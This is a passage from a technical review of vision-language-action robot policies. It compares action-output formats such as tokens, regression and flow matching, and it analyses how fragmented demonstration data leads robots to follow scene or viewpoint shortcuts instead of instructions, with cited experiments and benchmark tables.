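Almost three quarters of the gain from the original model to the L1 regression version came from predicting chunks in a single pass, while the model still used bins. Replacing the bins with continuous values added about five points, which Kim and colleagues attribute to greater precision. Diffusion, which is closely related to flow matching, removes noise from an action in small steps. It was no more successful than regression and much slower, though on the Long suite it did almost as well with 10 steps as with 50.

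If half of the demonstrators pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a policy trained by regression can still steer the gripper into the cup. L1 loss is no safer than squared error here, because every path between the left and right routes has the same average distance from the demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT may score highly on LIBERO because the tasks seldom involve such choices, or because the image usually contains enough information to predict which option the demonstrator chose.

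Continuous outputs do not prevent visual shortcuts either. When Kim and colleagues moved to a two-armed robot with several cameras, they found that policies could rely on spurious visual correlations and neglect the instruction, so they added a component to counter this.

### Flow matching in a separate action expert

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) generates continuous actions without averaging the alternatives. It adds an "action expert" to PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters. The expert is a second set of weights, with 300 million parameters, that handles only the robot's joint positions and movements. It uses what PaliGemma computes from the image and the instruction.

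To create a training example, the software takes a recorded action chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε and mixes them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the recorded action). The expert sees the mixture and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action, A − ε. The paper prints this target with the opposite sign, ε − A, but the rule for generating actions works only with A − ε.

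When the robot acts, the model starts from fresh noise and moves a short way in the predicted direction:

A^{τ+δ} = A^τ + δ · v_θ(A^τ, o),

where v_θ is the expert's prediction, o now stands for everything the model receives, including the instruction, and δ is the step size. The researchers use ten steps of 0.1. Suppose the right value for one part of the movement is 0.6 and the noise happens to be −0.4. The direction is then 1.0, and a perfect expert would take the value to −0.3 after one step, −0.2 after two and 0.6 after ten.

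The starting noise determines whether the movement goes left or right at the cup. The first steps are a compromise between the two, because the mixture gives little indication of the side at that point. As the partly formed movement starts to resemble one side more, the predicted direction points increasingly to that side. Repeated runs therefore produce some movements to the left and some to the right, with few through the middle.

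The expert refines all 50 movements of a chunk together. The backbone processes the images and instruction once per chunk, and only the small expert runs ten times. This is why π0 takes 100 milliseconds, while its FAST version takes 750.

Flow matching takes more computation to train. *FAST* reports that its token version of π0 matched the original with a fifth of the training computation, and that it followed instructions more closely in tests on DROID. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) also lists training computation among the method's drawbacks, along with the delay from repeated steps. It proposes starting from the movements the robot has just made instead of from random noise, because they are usually closer to the next movements.

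### Hybrids

Models train faster with tokens but run faster with continuous outputs, so some developers train with tokens first and then add continuous outputs to control the robot. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) first train the whole model to predict tokens. FAST encodes the actions, and the same next-token loss covers captions, questions about images and recordings from many robots. In this phase, 97.6% of the examples come from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks. A second phase adds an action expert and trains it by flow matching, and the expert's output controls the finished robot.

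π0.5 also writes a short text before it moves. Asked to clean a kitchen, it might first output "pick up the plate". The action expert receives this intermediate command in place of the original request, so the instruction can influence the movement only through the text. If the model writes the wrong subtask because the kitchen resembles one from training, the expert may carry it out perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

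*LabVLA* (2026), which presents a model for laboratory robots, reports that a flow-matching head trains unstably on a VLM not trained on actions. It therefore trains the VLM to predict FAST tokens before attaching the head. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* trains the VLM backbone on action tokens and blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching it, which improved instruction following.

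### Four heads on one backbone

Comparing models such as OpenVLA and π0 cannot show which format is better, because their backbones and training data also differ. In October 2026, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues published a more controlled test in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* They attached four kinds of action head to PaliGemma and trained each on the same mixture of robot data. Two heads produced continuous values, one by regression with squared error and the other by flow matching. The other two chose among 512 equal bins for each value.

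One of the discrete heads predicts all tokens of a chunk in a single pass. The other uses discrete flow, which starts from random or blank tokens. At each step it predicts the whole chunk from the image and the current tokens, then replaces a random subset of them with its predictions. A token chosen early can influence the others, and later steps can correct it.

The single-pass head chooses every token independently, which leads to what Yi and colleagues call factorisation error. Suppose a chunk has four movements and the robot can pass the cup on either side. The head may correctly learn that each movement goes left in half of the demonstrations. But if it samples each movement separately, all four go the same way only one time in eight. Otherwise, the arm changes sides partway and may hit the cup. Always taking the most probable token, as the researchers did, does not solve the problem.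 If left is slightly more probable for the first two movements and right for the last two, the arm still swerves into the cup.

The same can happen within a single movement. If demonstrators turn the gripper one way when they pass on the left and the other way when they pass on the right, independent choices can combine the left-hand path with the right-hand turn. Written as a formula, the head computes

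p(z | o) = Πⱼ pⱼ(zⱼ | o),

where z is the whole chunk, zⱼ is one of its tokens and o again includes the instruction. Even if every factor is correct, the product contains no information about which tokens belong together. RT-2 avoids this particular problem because it predicts each number from the ones before it.

The researchers also tested classifier-free guidance. During training, they sometimes replaced the model's input with a blank, so that the head also learned which movements are common in general. At run time, the software compares both predictions and scores each bin k as

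p(k | o)^{1+λ} / p(k | blank)^λ,

where a larger λ means stronger guidance. Suppose bin 100 has a probability of 0.5 with or without the input, while bin 200 has 0.4 with it and 0.1 without. At λ = 2, the value used in the tests, the scores are 0.5 and 6.4, so the software chooses bin 200. Guidance thus favours movements that the current input makes unusually likely.

The table gives success rates on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and includes an additional head that generates the movements of a chunk one after another.

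| Action head | Success on RoboCasa |
|---|---|
| Discrete, single pass | 27.1% |
| Discrete, single pass, with guidance | 49.2% |
| Discrete, one movement after another | 42.8% |
| Discrete, one movement after another, with guidance | 48.3% |
| Discrete flow | 52.3% |
| Discrete flow, with guidance | 53.9% |
| Continuous regression | 38.8% |
| Continuous flow | 52.7% |

The two flow heads' results are so close that they give little reason to prefer either format. How a head coordinates the parts of a movement matters much more. Discrete flow produced less than a fifth as many incompatible alternatives within a chunk as the single-pass head.

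Yi and colleagues also conclude that single-pass discrete prediction beats continuous regression. On RoboCasa, this holds only with guidance; without it, the discrete head trails regression by almost 12 points. They did not apply guidance to regression, which outputs one movement and has no probabilities to sharpen. Kim and colleagues also found regression ahead on LIBERO, by five points over a single-pass discrete head without guidance. They suspected a lack of precision, but factorisation error is at least as plausible, because their discrete head also predicted all its tokens at once.

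Other measurements support this reading. The four heads had similar average position errors, which did not consistently match their success rates. The discrete heads had also learned which bins are neighbours, although uniform bins do not encode this. The bin with the most similar learned representation was directly adjacent for 88% of bins in the single-pass head and for all bins in the discrete-flow head.

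When the observation changed along a recorded movement, the discrete heads changed their predictions by amounts closer to the human demonstrator's. The continuous heads reacted too little, and continuous flow stayed closer to movements from the training data than discrete flow did. This is weak evidence against the idea that tokens make a policy less responsive to its input. A policy can still react strongly to the wrong part of the image. Guidance has the same limitation, because it compares the full input with a blank one and could amplify the influence of a red tray as easily as a spoon's.

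Discrete flow reached 53.9% with plain bins, but only 46.2% with FAST and 38.2% with residual quantisation, which are more elaborate tokenizers. This is consistent with FAST's earlier success, because FAST was designed for models that predict tokens one at a time and can end up copying the previous one. A single-pass head has no previous token to copy, and discrete flow starts without any correct tokens.

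### Formats in current use

According to Yi and colleagues, most of today's VLA models generate continuous actions by flow matching or diffusion. Tokens remain common in research and in training hybrid models. The table draws on the classifications by Lian and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

| How the model produces actions | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tokens | RT-2, OpenVLA, FASTer, Galaxea's G0.5 |
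| Direct regression | OpenVLA-OFT |
| Flow matching or diffusion | π0, NVIDIA's GR00T models |
| Token training, continuous output | π0.5, LabVLA |

OpenVLA-OFT produces actions by regression, but it inherits weights from OpenVLA, which learned its actions as tokens. π0.5 also learned much of its robot control from tokens before it had an action expert. If either model follows a spurious cue, it may have learned that cue during token training, even though its output is now continuous. A fair test of the claim about action tokens therefore has to control the action format throughout robot training as well as in the final head.

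## How demonstration data links irrelevant cues to actions

Imitation learning produced policies that relied on irrelevant cues years before RT-2, in networks with no language model or text vocabulary, so token outputs cannot be the only cause of such shortcuts. The older research traces the shortcuts to the demonstrations, and more recent work has measured how strongly cues are associated with actions in robot data.

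### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road, this network brakes only when the light is on, but the light stays off until the car brakes. The second network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

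This failure, known as causal confusion, occurs when a policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. A typical symptom is that extra information makes the policy worse. De Haan and colleagues looked for this symptom in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each, they trained two policies on the same demonstrations, one of them with the previous action added to its input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both policies predicted the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. When they had to act, the policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action scored lower in the game despite having a lower loss on unseen demonstrations.

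The paper also cites an experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, though the collision counts varied widely.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same pattern, in which a policy has low loss on recordings but controls poorly in use. The loss cannot be used to detect the problem because the expert's behaviour makes the cue and the action occur together in every recording, including those set aside for validation. Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine what it sees next, and the cue can appear without the action it accompanied in the recordings.

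*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common form of this problem, in which a policy that sees past observations copies its previous action. In the FAST experiments, the models that repeated their first movement had the same problem, with earlier tokens as the cue.

De Haan and colleagues propose separating causes from accompanying cues by intervening, for example by switching the brake light on by hand and seeing whether the expert brakes. Their method trains one network that can act on any subset of its input variables. It then tries different subsets in the environment and keeps those that earn the most reward. On the two control tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to find the true causes. The method works much less well when the input mixes causes with nuisance variables, as the pixels of a camera image do.

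The cues that mislead VLA models are often fixed for a whole demonstration, unlike a brake light, which turns on during the drive because the driver brakes. A camera angle, for example, does not affect where the spoon is, and the robot's movements do not change the angle. The angle still predicts the movement because a laboratory recorded certain tasks from that angle.

### Relevant and irrelevant factors

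Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a formal account of this kind of cue. They treat an observation x, which includes the instruction, as the product of two groups of factors:

x = g(u, v).

Here, u stands for everything that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for everything else, such as the camera viewpoint and the background. The correct action y depends only on u, so p(y | x) = p(y | u). A policy has learned a shortcut if its output also depends on v.

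Such a policy can fit the demonstrations only if u and v are statistically dependent in the training data. Suppose laboratory A always films from the left and keeps its spoon at the left end of the counter, while laboratory B films from the right and keeps its spoon at the right end. Camera position and spoon position don't vary within either laboratory's recordings, so they aren't correlated there. Pooling the two datasets creates the correlation.

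The division into u and v is a simplification. A network must account for the viewpoint to locate the spoon from the pixels, even though the viewpoint does not affect where the gripper should go. The robot's appearance is also partly relevant in Open X-Embodiment, because it helps indicate what the action numbers mean.

### Two datasets with nothing in common

To measure the link between u and v, Xing and colleagues use entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A factor with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n, so one with four such values has 2 bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which learning v reduces the uncertainty about u. It is zero if the two are independent. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a normalised value between 0 and 1:

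Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Now take two datasets of equal size that share no value of u and no value of v. Assume also that u and v are independent within each dataset. Specifying u in the pooled data takes one bit to say which dataset it belongs to, plus the average uncertainty that remains within a dataset. The same goes for v:

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2 and H(v) = 1 + (H(v₁) + H(v₂))/2.

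Seeing v reveals which dataset a recording comes from. It reveals nothing more about u, because the factors are independent within each dataset. The mutual information is therefore exactly one bit. If C is the sum of the four within-dataset entropies, then

Ī(u, v) = 2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4).

The table shows what happens as each laboratory adds variety, assuming that all values are equally common.

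| Values of each factor in each dataset | C in bits | H(u) and H(v), each | Mutual information | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1/3 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 bits | 1 bit | 1/5 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that diversity within datasets weakens spurious correlations. It does lower the normalised mutual information, but only because the entropies in the denominator grow. The mutual information itself stays at one bit. If laboratory A films from sixteen angles on the left and laboratory B from sixteen on the right, the angle still identifies the laboratory with certainty. Variety may make the cue harder to learn or less useful for predicting the exact movement, but only overlap between the datasets can remove the link.

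Their next result concerns overlap. For each factor and each dataset, they take the share of recordings whose value also occurs in the other dataset. The sum K of these four shares runs from 0, for no overlap, to 4, for complete overlap. They state that

Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − K)/(C + 4 − K),

which would make the link disappear at K = 4. However, the proof works only if each shared value is equally common in both datasets. Suppose both laboratories use both camera positions and both ends of the counter, but A chooses left for each factor 90% of the time and B chooses right 90% of the time. K is then 4 and the formula gives zero. Yet the camera and the spoon are on the same side in 82% of the pooled recordings, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits. Laboratories therefore need to match how often each value occurs as well as share the values.

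*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real example of such an imbalance. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf with a horizontal or a vertical motion, depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a different background colour. A method called Cupid traced failures in front of a white background to the demonstrations that combined this background with horizontal pulling. After the researchers rebalanced the data accordingly, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials. Another method, which trained classifiers to distinguish failed from successful states, wrongly identified the stacked book as the cause.

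### What ignoring the instruction costs

A related calculation shows how little a policy may lose if it ignores language. From here on, v stands for the whole image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The lowest possible imitation loss is H(a | v, ℓ) for a policy that uses both inputs and H(a | v) for one that uses only the image. The difference between them is the mutual information between action and instruction, given the image:

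Let v be the camera image, ℓ the language instruction and a the demonstrated action. Once the image is known, the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action by H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v). This reduction can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If each scene in the demonstrations almost always appears with the same instruction, the instruction adds little information about the action, and a model can fit the data nearly as well from the image alone.

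The second equality holds because mutual information is symmetric, and the inequality holds because the entropy of an instruction cannot be negative. The instruction can therefore improve the prediction of the action by at most the information it adds to the image. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) both derive this bound.

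Suppose a view of the kitchen counter comes with "put the spoon on the towel" 99% of the time and with one other instruction 1% of the time. Then

H(ℓ | v) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

A policy that ignores the instruction loses at most 0.08 bits per recorded step on average. This limit depends on the alternative instructions and rises to 0.15 bits if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over a hundred of them. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 256 bins loses 8 bits on a single number.

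Xu and colleagues argue that robot datasets are usually close to this situation. A demonstration contains many images but only one instruction, and images from demonstrations with different instructions seldom look alike. The bound applies to any policy that minimises this loss, whatever its action format.

### Whether training finds the vision-only policy

The bound compares the best policy that uses the instruction with the best one that ignores it, but it does not determine which kind training produces. The policy that uses the instruction still has a loss at least as low as the other. In the kitchen example, most of the possible reduction in loss also comes from a few recordings. If the two instructions require different movements, the best policy that sees only the image gives the rarer movement a probability of 1%. Each recording of that movement then has a loss of 6.6 bits, which produces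 large corrections during training.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training ends with a vision-only policy. In *APT* (2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues repeat the bound and add that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is biased towards this policy if the action expert starts from random weights. They argue that this happens because a policy without language is simpler, which is plausible, but they do not prove it. If the image always determined the instruction, policies with and without language could have the same loss, and which one training produced would depend on how the network learns.

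*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) attributes shortcuts to differences in how easily a network learns each cue. A network may favour an irrelevant cue that is easy to learn over a relevant one, even if the relevant one predicts the action better. Xing and colleagues show how this can happen in a linear model that predicts the action as ω₁u + ω₂v, where v is an irrelevant factor and both weights start at zero.

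Suppose the correct action is −1 in one dataset and +1 in the other. The relevant factor u is also −1 and +1, but the irrelevant factor v is −3 and +3 because the two scenes look very different. If both weights start at zero and the loss is squared error, the initial gradients are −2 for ω₁, the weight on u, and −6 for ω₂, the weight on v, so ω₂ grows three times as fast. Training ends at ω₁ = 0.1 and ω₂ = 0.3, which fits every recording exactly, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. Weights of 1 and 0 would fit just as well, but gradient descent does not reach them from this starting point. If the scenes are then swapped, so that u = 1 comes with v = −3, the prediction is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, close to the other dataset's action of −1.

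Xing and colleagues use this calculation to explain why policies may follow images more readily than text. A VLA model is far from linear and starts from pretrained weights, so the calculation shows a possible mechanism but cannot predict which cue a particular model will learn.

Lian and colleagues tested how well a policy performs without language by training a VLA model with the instructions masked and comparing it with the same design trained normally. The table gives success rates in per cent. SimplerEnv, also called SIMPLER, simulates real robot scenes, and for this test both versions trained on real recordings.

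| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2 | near 0 |

A model needs little more than the image to succeed on RoboCasa and three of the LIBERO suites, so success there cannot show whether it follows instructions. The ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite share a starting image, and the 9.8% success rate there is about what a policy would achieve by choosing a task at random.

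The normally trained model's 97.4% on Goal is strong evidence that it learned to use instructions where the training data required it, even though it trained on the other three suites at the same time. A model may well use language in one scene and the image alone in another. On the real recordings, the masked model's training loss was 0.13, about 60% higher than the full model's 0.08, so the instructions did carry useful information there, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

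### How fragmented Open X-Embodiment is

To see how far Open X-Embodiment resembles the case of laboratories A and B, Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of its datasets, a selection that several developers have used for training. They passed the first image of every recording through two pretrained vision networks, which convert it into a list of numbers. Similar images yield similar lists. The diversity of a dataset is then

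S = 1 / E[exp(−t‖x − x′‖²)],

where x and x′ are the lists for two randomly chosen recordings, E is the average over such pairs, and t determines how similar two images must be to count as near-duplicates. A dataset of identical images scores 1.

Every robot dataset scored far below the collections of web images and captions used for comparison. Even DROID, whose makers had aimed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. The score grows exponentially with distance, so a score a thousand times lower does not mean a thousand times fewer scenes. At t = 20, the value used in the published comparison, a dataset in which all pairs have a squared distance of 0.5 scores about 22,000, while one in which they all have a squared distance of 1 scores about 485 million.

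The robot datasets also barely overlap. In a two-dimensional map of image features, they form separate clusters, while the web collections intermingle. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks occur in more than one dataset, and most of the datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. Instructions are worded more similarly across the robot datasets than across the web collections, because most of the tasks draw on the same few skills. The linear model relies on the visual cue when, as here, images differ a lot and instructions differ little.

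Some datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley's AutoLab, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, at about the same times as the task changed. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. Both datasets violate the assumption that u and v are independent within a dataset, so the formula 4/(C + 4) may understate the link. Language Table also has separate clusters, but they come from occasional lighting changes unrelated to the task, so they do not encourage a shortcut.

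This analysis mainly covers what the scenes look like. Xing and colleagues could not measure how much the positions of target objects vary, and they did not identify which cues large models learn from the collection. They did find that three released models picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. They also note that π0.5 and Gemini Robotics rely largely on other, more carefully controlled data. They see this as support for their account, though the developers may have had other reasons for choosing that data.

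### Viewpoint experiments in LIBERO

To test whether fragmentation causes shortcuts, Xing and colleagues built small datasets in which they controlled the link between camera angle and bowl position. They used LIBERO's Spatial suite, whose tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and removed the second bowl so that only one object could be the target. Half of the training data paired one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions, and the other half paired different angles with different positions. In the test, they swapped the angles between the two sets of positions.

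The evaluation measured the success rate and a shortcut score. People watched videos of the trials and scored each one 1 if the robot clearly carried out the task associated with the camera angle, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed. The shortcut score distinguishes a policy that does the wrong task from one that attempts the right task but performs it poorly under an unfamiliar angle.

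The experiments covered three policies. MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, outputs tokens. π0 uses flow matching and had already trained on large amounts of robot data. Diffusion Policy generates continuous actions and receives no instruction. When the camera angles varied little within each half and differed greatly between the halves, all three learned the shortcut and had a success rate of zero. Widening each range of angles, or moving the two ranges closer together, lowered the shortcut score and eventually led to some successes. At intermediate settings, a policy no longer followed the camera angle but still could not do the task.

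More bowl positions in each half also helped MiniVLA and π0, but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suspect that a policy without instructions has trouble identifying which features matter. They chose different camera settings for each policy, near the point where its behaviour changed, so the results can't be used to rank the three designs or to estimate how often real datasets reach that point.

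In one experiment, researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success rate in the swapped test fell to zero. With two viewpoints and five tasks for each, the viewpoint narrows the ten tasks down to five, which is one bit of information. With a separate viewpoint for every task, it identifies the task completely, which is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task rises from 0.46 to 1. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that more data helps only if it introduces the relevant variation. Here, that would have meant filming the same task from several viewpoints.

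Another group has since repeated the swapped-viewpoint test. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA model to output continuous actions by minimising the L1 loss. After the swap, the model never completed the requested task and had a shortcut score of 0.73, so most of its failures came from doing the other viewpoint's task.

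### Bridging data on a real arm

Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with two cameras. The left camera recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera recorded 20 of it doing the same with a snack bag. Both bags lay on the table every time, so the objects in view did not reveal the task, but the viewpoint did. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the model often picked up the bag that had been paired with that viewpoint in the demonstrations.

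One change to the training data added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. The other used an image-generation model, ZeroNVS, to create a version of every picture from the other camera's viewpoint.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
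| With synthetic pictures from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object links the two datasets. Before it was added, the viewpoint determined the instruction, so a policy lost nothing by ignoring language. Afterwards, each viewpoint appeared with two instructions. If these were equally common, knowing the viewpoint left one bit of uncertainty about the instruction, and the mutual information between viewpoint and target object fell from 1 bit to 0.5. The new demonstrations still did not show the snack bag from the left or the tissue bag from the right. The model evidently applied what it had learned from the third object to the other two, which suggests that a laboratory may not have to record every task from every viewpoint.

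The experiment had only ten trials per condition. The improvement from 0.2 to 0.75 is still convincing, but the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 could be due to chance. The third object also added demonstrations and a new instruction. Xing and colleagues report no comparison with an equal number of extra demonstrations from a single viewpoint, which would show how much of the gain came from the bridge itself.

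Synthetic data can also break links between objects and scenes. In another test, the arm learned to handle a banana with a yellow tablecloth in front of one camera, and a watermelon without a tablecloth in front of the other. Software cut the target object out of each picture, filled in the background, pasted in an object from the other scene and put the original object back elsewhere as a distraction. With these altered pictures, π0's shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25.

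The same procedure was less effective in SIMPLER, where the score fell from 1.0 to 0.68. Cutting out and replacing objects cleanly is difficult, so the researchers used a simplified version and reported only whether the shortcut weakened, not how often the robot completed the task. They have not tried either kind of synthetic image on all of Open X-Embodiment, where the cost of altering millions of images and the errors the software introduces could become serious problems.

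## What shortcuts look like in a robot's behaviour

A robot that follows a shortcut can smoothly complete the wrong task or reach for the wrong place. To expose this, researchers change the scene or the instruction so that the shortcut and the instruction call for different movements, then record where the arm goes.

### Two kinds of shortcut

A policy with a scene shortcut does the task usually demonstrated in that scene, regardless of the instruction. A policy with an instruction shortcut makes a memorised movement or goes to a memorised place when given the instruction, without checking the image. A policy that uses neither shortcut has to rely on grounding, which means linking a word in the instruction to the right object where it currently appears in the image.

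Suppose all demonstrations at one kitchen counter show the arm putting a spoon on a towel. The spoon lies on the left, and a mug that nobody touches stands on the right. The robot has learned to move the mug only at a different counter, where the mug stood at the back. A tester at the first counter can either rearrange the objects or change the instruction.

| Policy | Spoon and mug exchange places, instruction names the spoon | Objects stay in place, instruction names the mug |
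|---|---|---|
| Grounded | right, to the spoon | right, to the mug |
| Scene shortcut | left, to the mug | left, to the spoon |
| Instruction shortcut | left, to the mug | back, where the mug stood in training |

Both are crossed tests, which pair a cue with a task in a combination absent from the training data. Swapping the objects reveals a shortcut but not which one, because both shortcuts send the arm to the left. The new instruction distinguishes the two shortcuts, as long as the mug's position in its own demonstrations differs from the positions of both objects in the test.

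*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports both tests for a fine-tuned policy that had to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers replaced the fruit's name with that of another object in the scene, the arm still reached for the original fruit in all 10 trials. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the fruit and another object, the arm grasped the fruit at its new place in only 3 of 18 trials. Either shortcut could explain the second result, but the first suggests that the policy followed the scene. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three of six models also followed the scene, while π0 and its relatives mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training.

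### Removing the instruction

The simplest way to look for a scene shortcut is to delete the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models on the ordinary LIBERO tasks with camera images but no text. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average without instruction | Average with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
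| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 97.1 |
| π0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 | 96.9 |
| π0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 94.2 |

For comparison, a model that Lian and colleagues trained without any instructions averaged 71.4% over the same four suites, which gives an idea of how well a policy can do from images alone. OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well as that model when tested without instructions, even though it was trained with them.

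Goal's ten tasks share a starting picture, so a model that was given no instruction but always completed one of them would be right in a tenth of the trials. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeed almost exactly that often, so they probably carried out some familiar task nearly every time. By the same reasoning, π0 completed one of the ten tasks in only about a third of its trials.

Fang and colleagues write that all three models retain high performance, but that description hardly fits π0, which scored low. π0 may depend more on the instruction, or the missing text may disrupt it because an empty instruction is unusual input. The result on Goal suggests that disruption plays a part. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered LIBERO instructions in five ways and found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively little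 to one that named an object not in the scene. A strong reaction to missing text is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the instructions it is given.

Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by training without instructions, so the model never learned to expect text. But the drop of about three points they found on RoboCasa measures how much the images reveal about the task, and a normally trained model may still use the words. Deleting the instruction also cannot show what a model does when the words and the scene point to different tasks.

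### New instructions in familiar scenes

To create that conflict, Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, where CF stands for "counterfactual". It keeps LIBERO's scenes but asks for tasks that nobody demonstrated in them, or hardly anybody, although the robot could carry them out. Its 50 tasks form four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in training.
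- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) brings new targets into tasks with several steps.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) adds objects that did not occur in fine-tuning.

Each model had 50 trials per task. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task. They also recorded the same two outcomes for the task from training. The table gives percentages averaged over the suites and includes X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters.

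| Model | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Touches familiar object | Completes familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

All four models completed the familiar task far more often than the one in the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT hardly responded to the new words. On CF-Object, it completed the familiar task in 97.6% of trials and never completed the requested one. π0, which was not trained on action tokens, also completed the familiar task in 45% of trials.

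Results differ widely between suites. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and completed the task in 34.4%, but on CF-Object it completed no tasks. Most of X-VLA's average comes from CF-Long, where it succeeded in 47.6% of trials, compared with less than 5% on each of the other suites. A model can evidently follow new instructions in some scenes but not in others.

A high score for the familiar object can come from an instruction shortcut as well as a scene shortcut. If the familiar object now stands where the requested one stood in other demonstrations, a model that has learned to link the instruction to that position will also grasp the familiar object. LIBERO-CF records which object the gripper touches but not why, so it is better at detecting failures to follow instructions than at explaining them.

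Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 tried to grasp in 50 trials for each type of instruction. With the training instruction, the grasp positions clustered tightly around the familiar object. With a new instruction, they were spread over both the requested object and the familiar one. With no instruction, they were mostly around the familiar object. The instruction had some effect on where the robot reached, but often too little to steer it away from the familiar object.

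The researchers then removed the familiar object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4%, and the success rate doubled from 20 to 40%. π0.5 improved most, from 24.4 to 54.4%. In many of the earlier failures, the model must have been able to complete the task but acted on the wrong object. Removing an object also leaves fewer wrong choices, so the models' bias towards the familiar object may not account for the whole gain. Even with that object gone, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 14.4% of trials.

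### When a colour word means a direction

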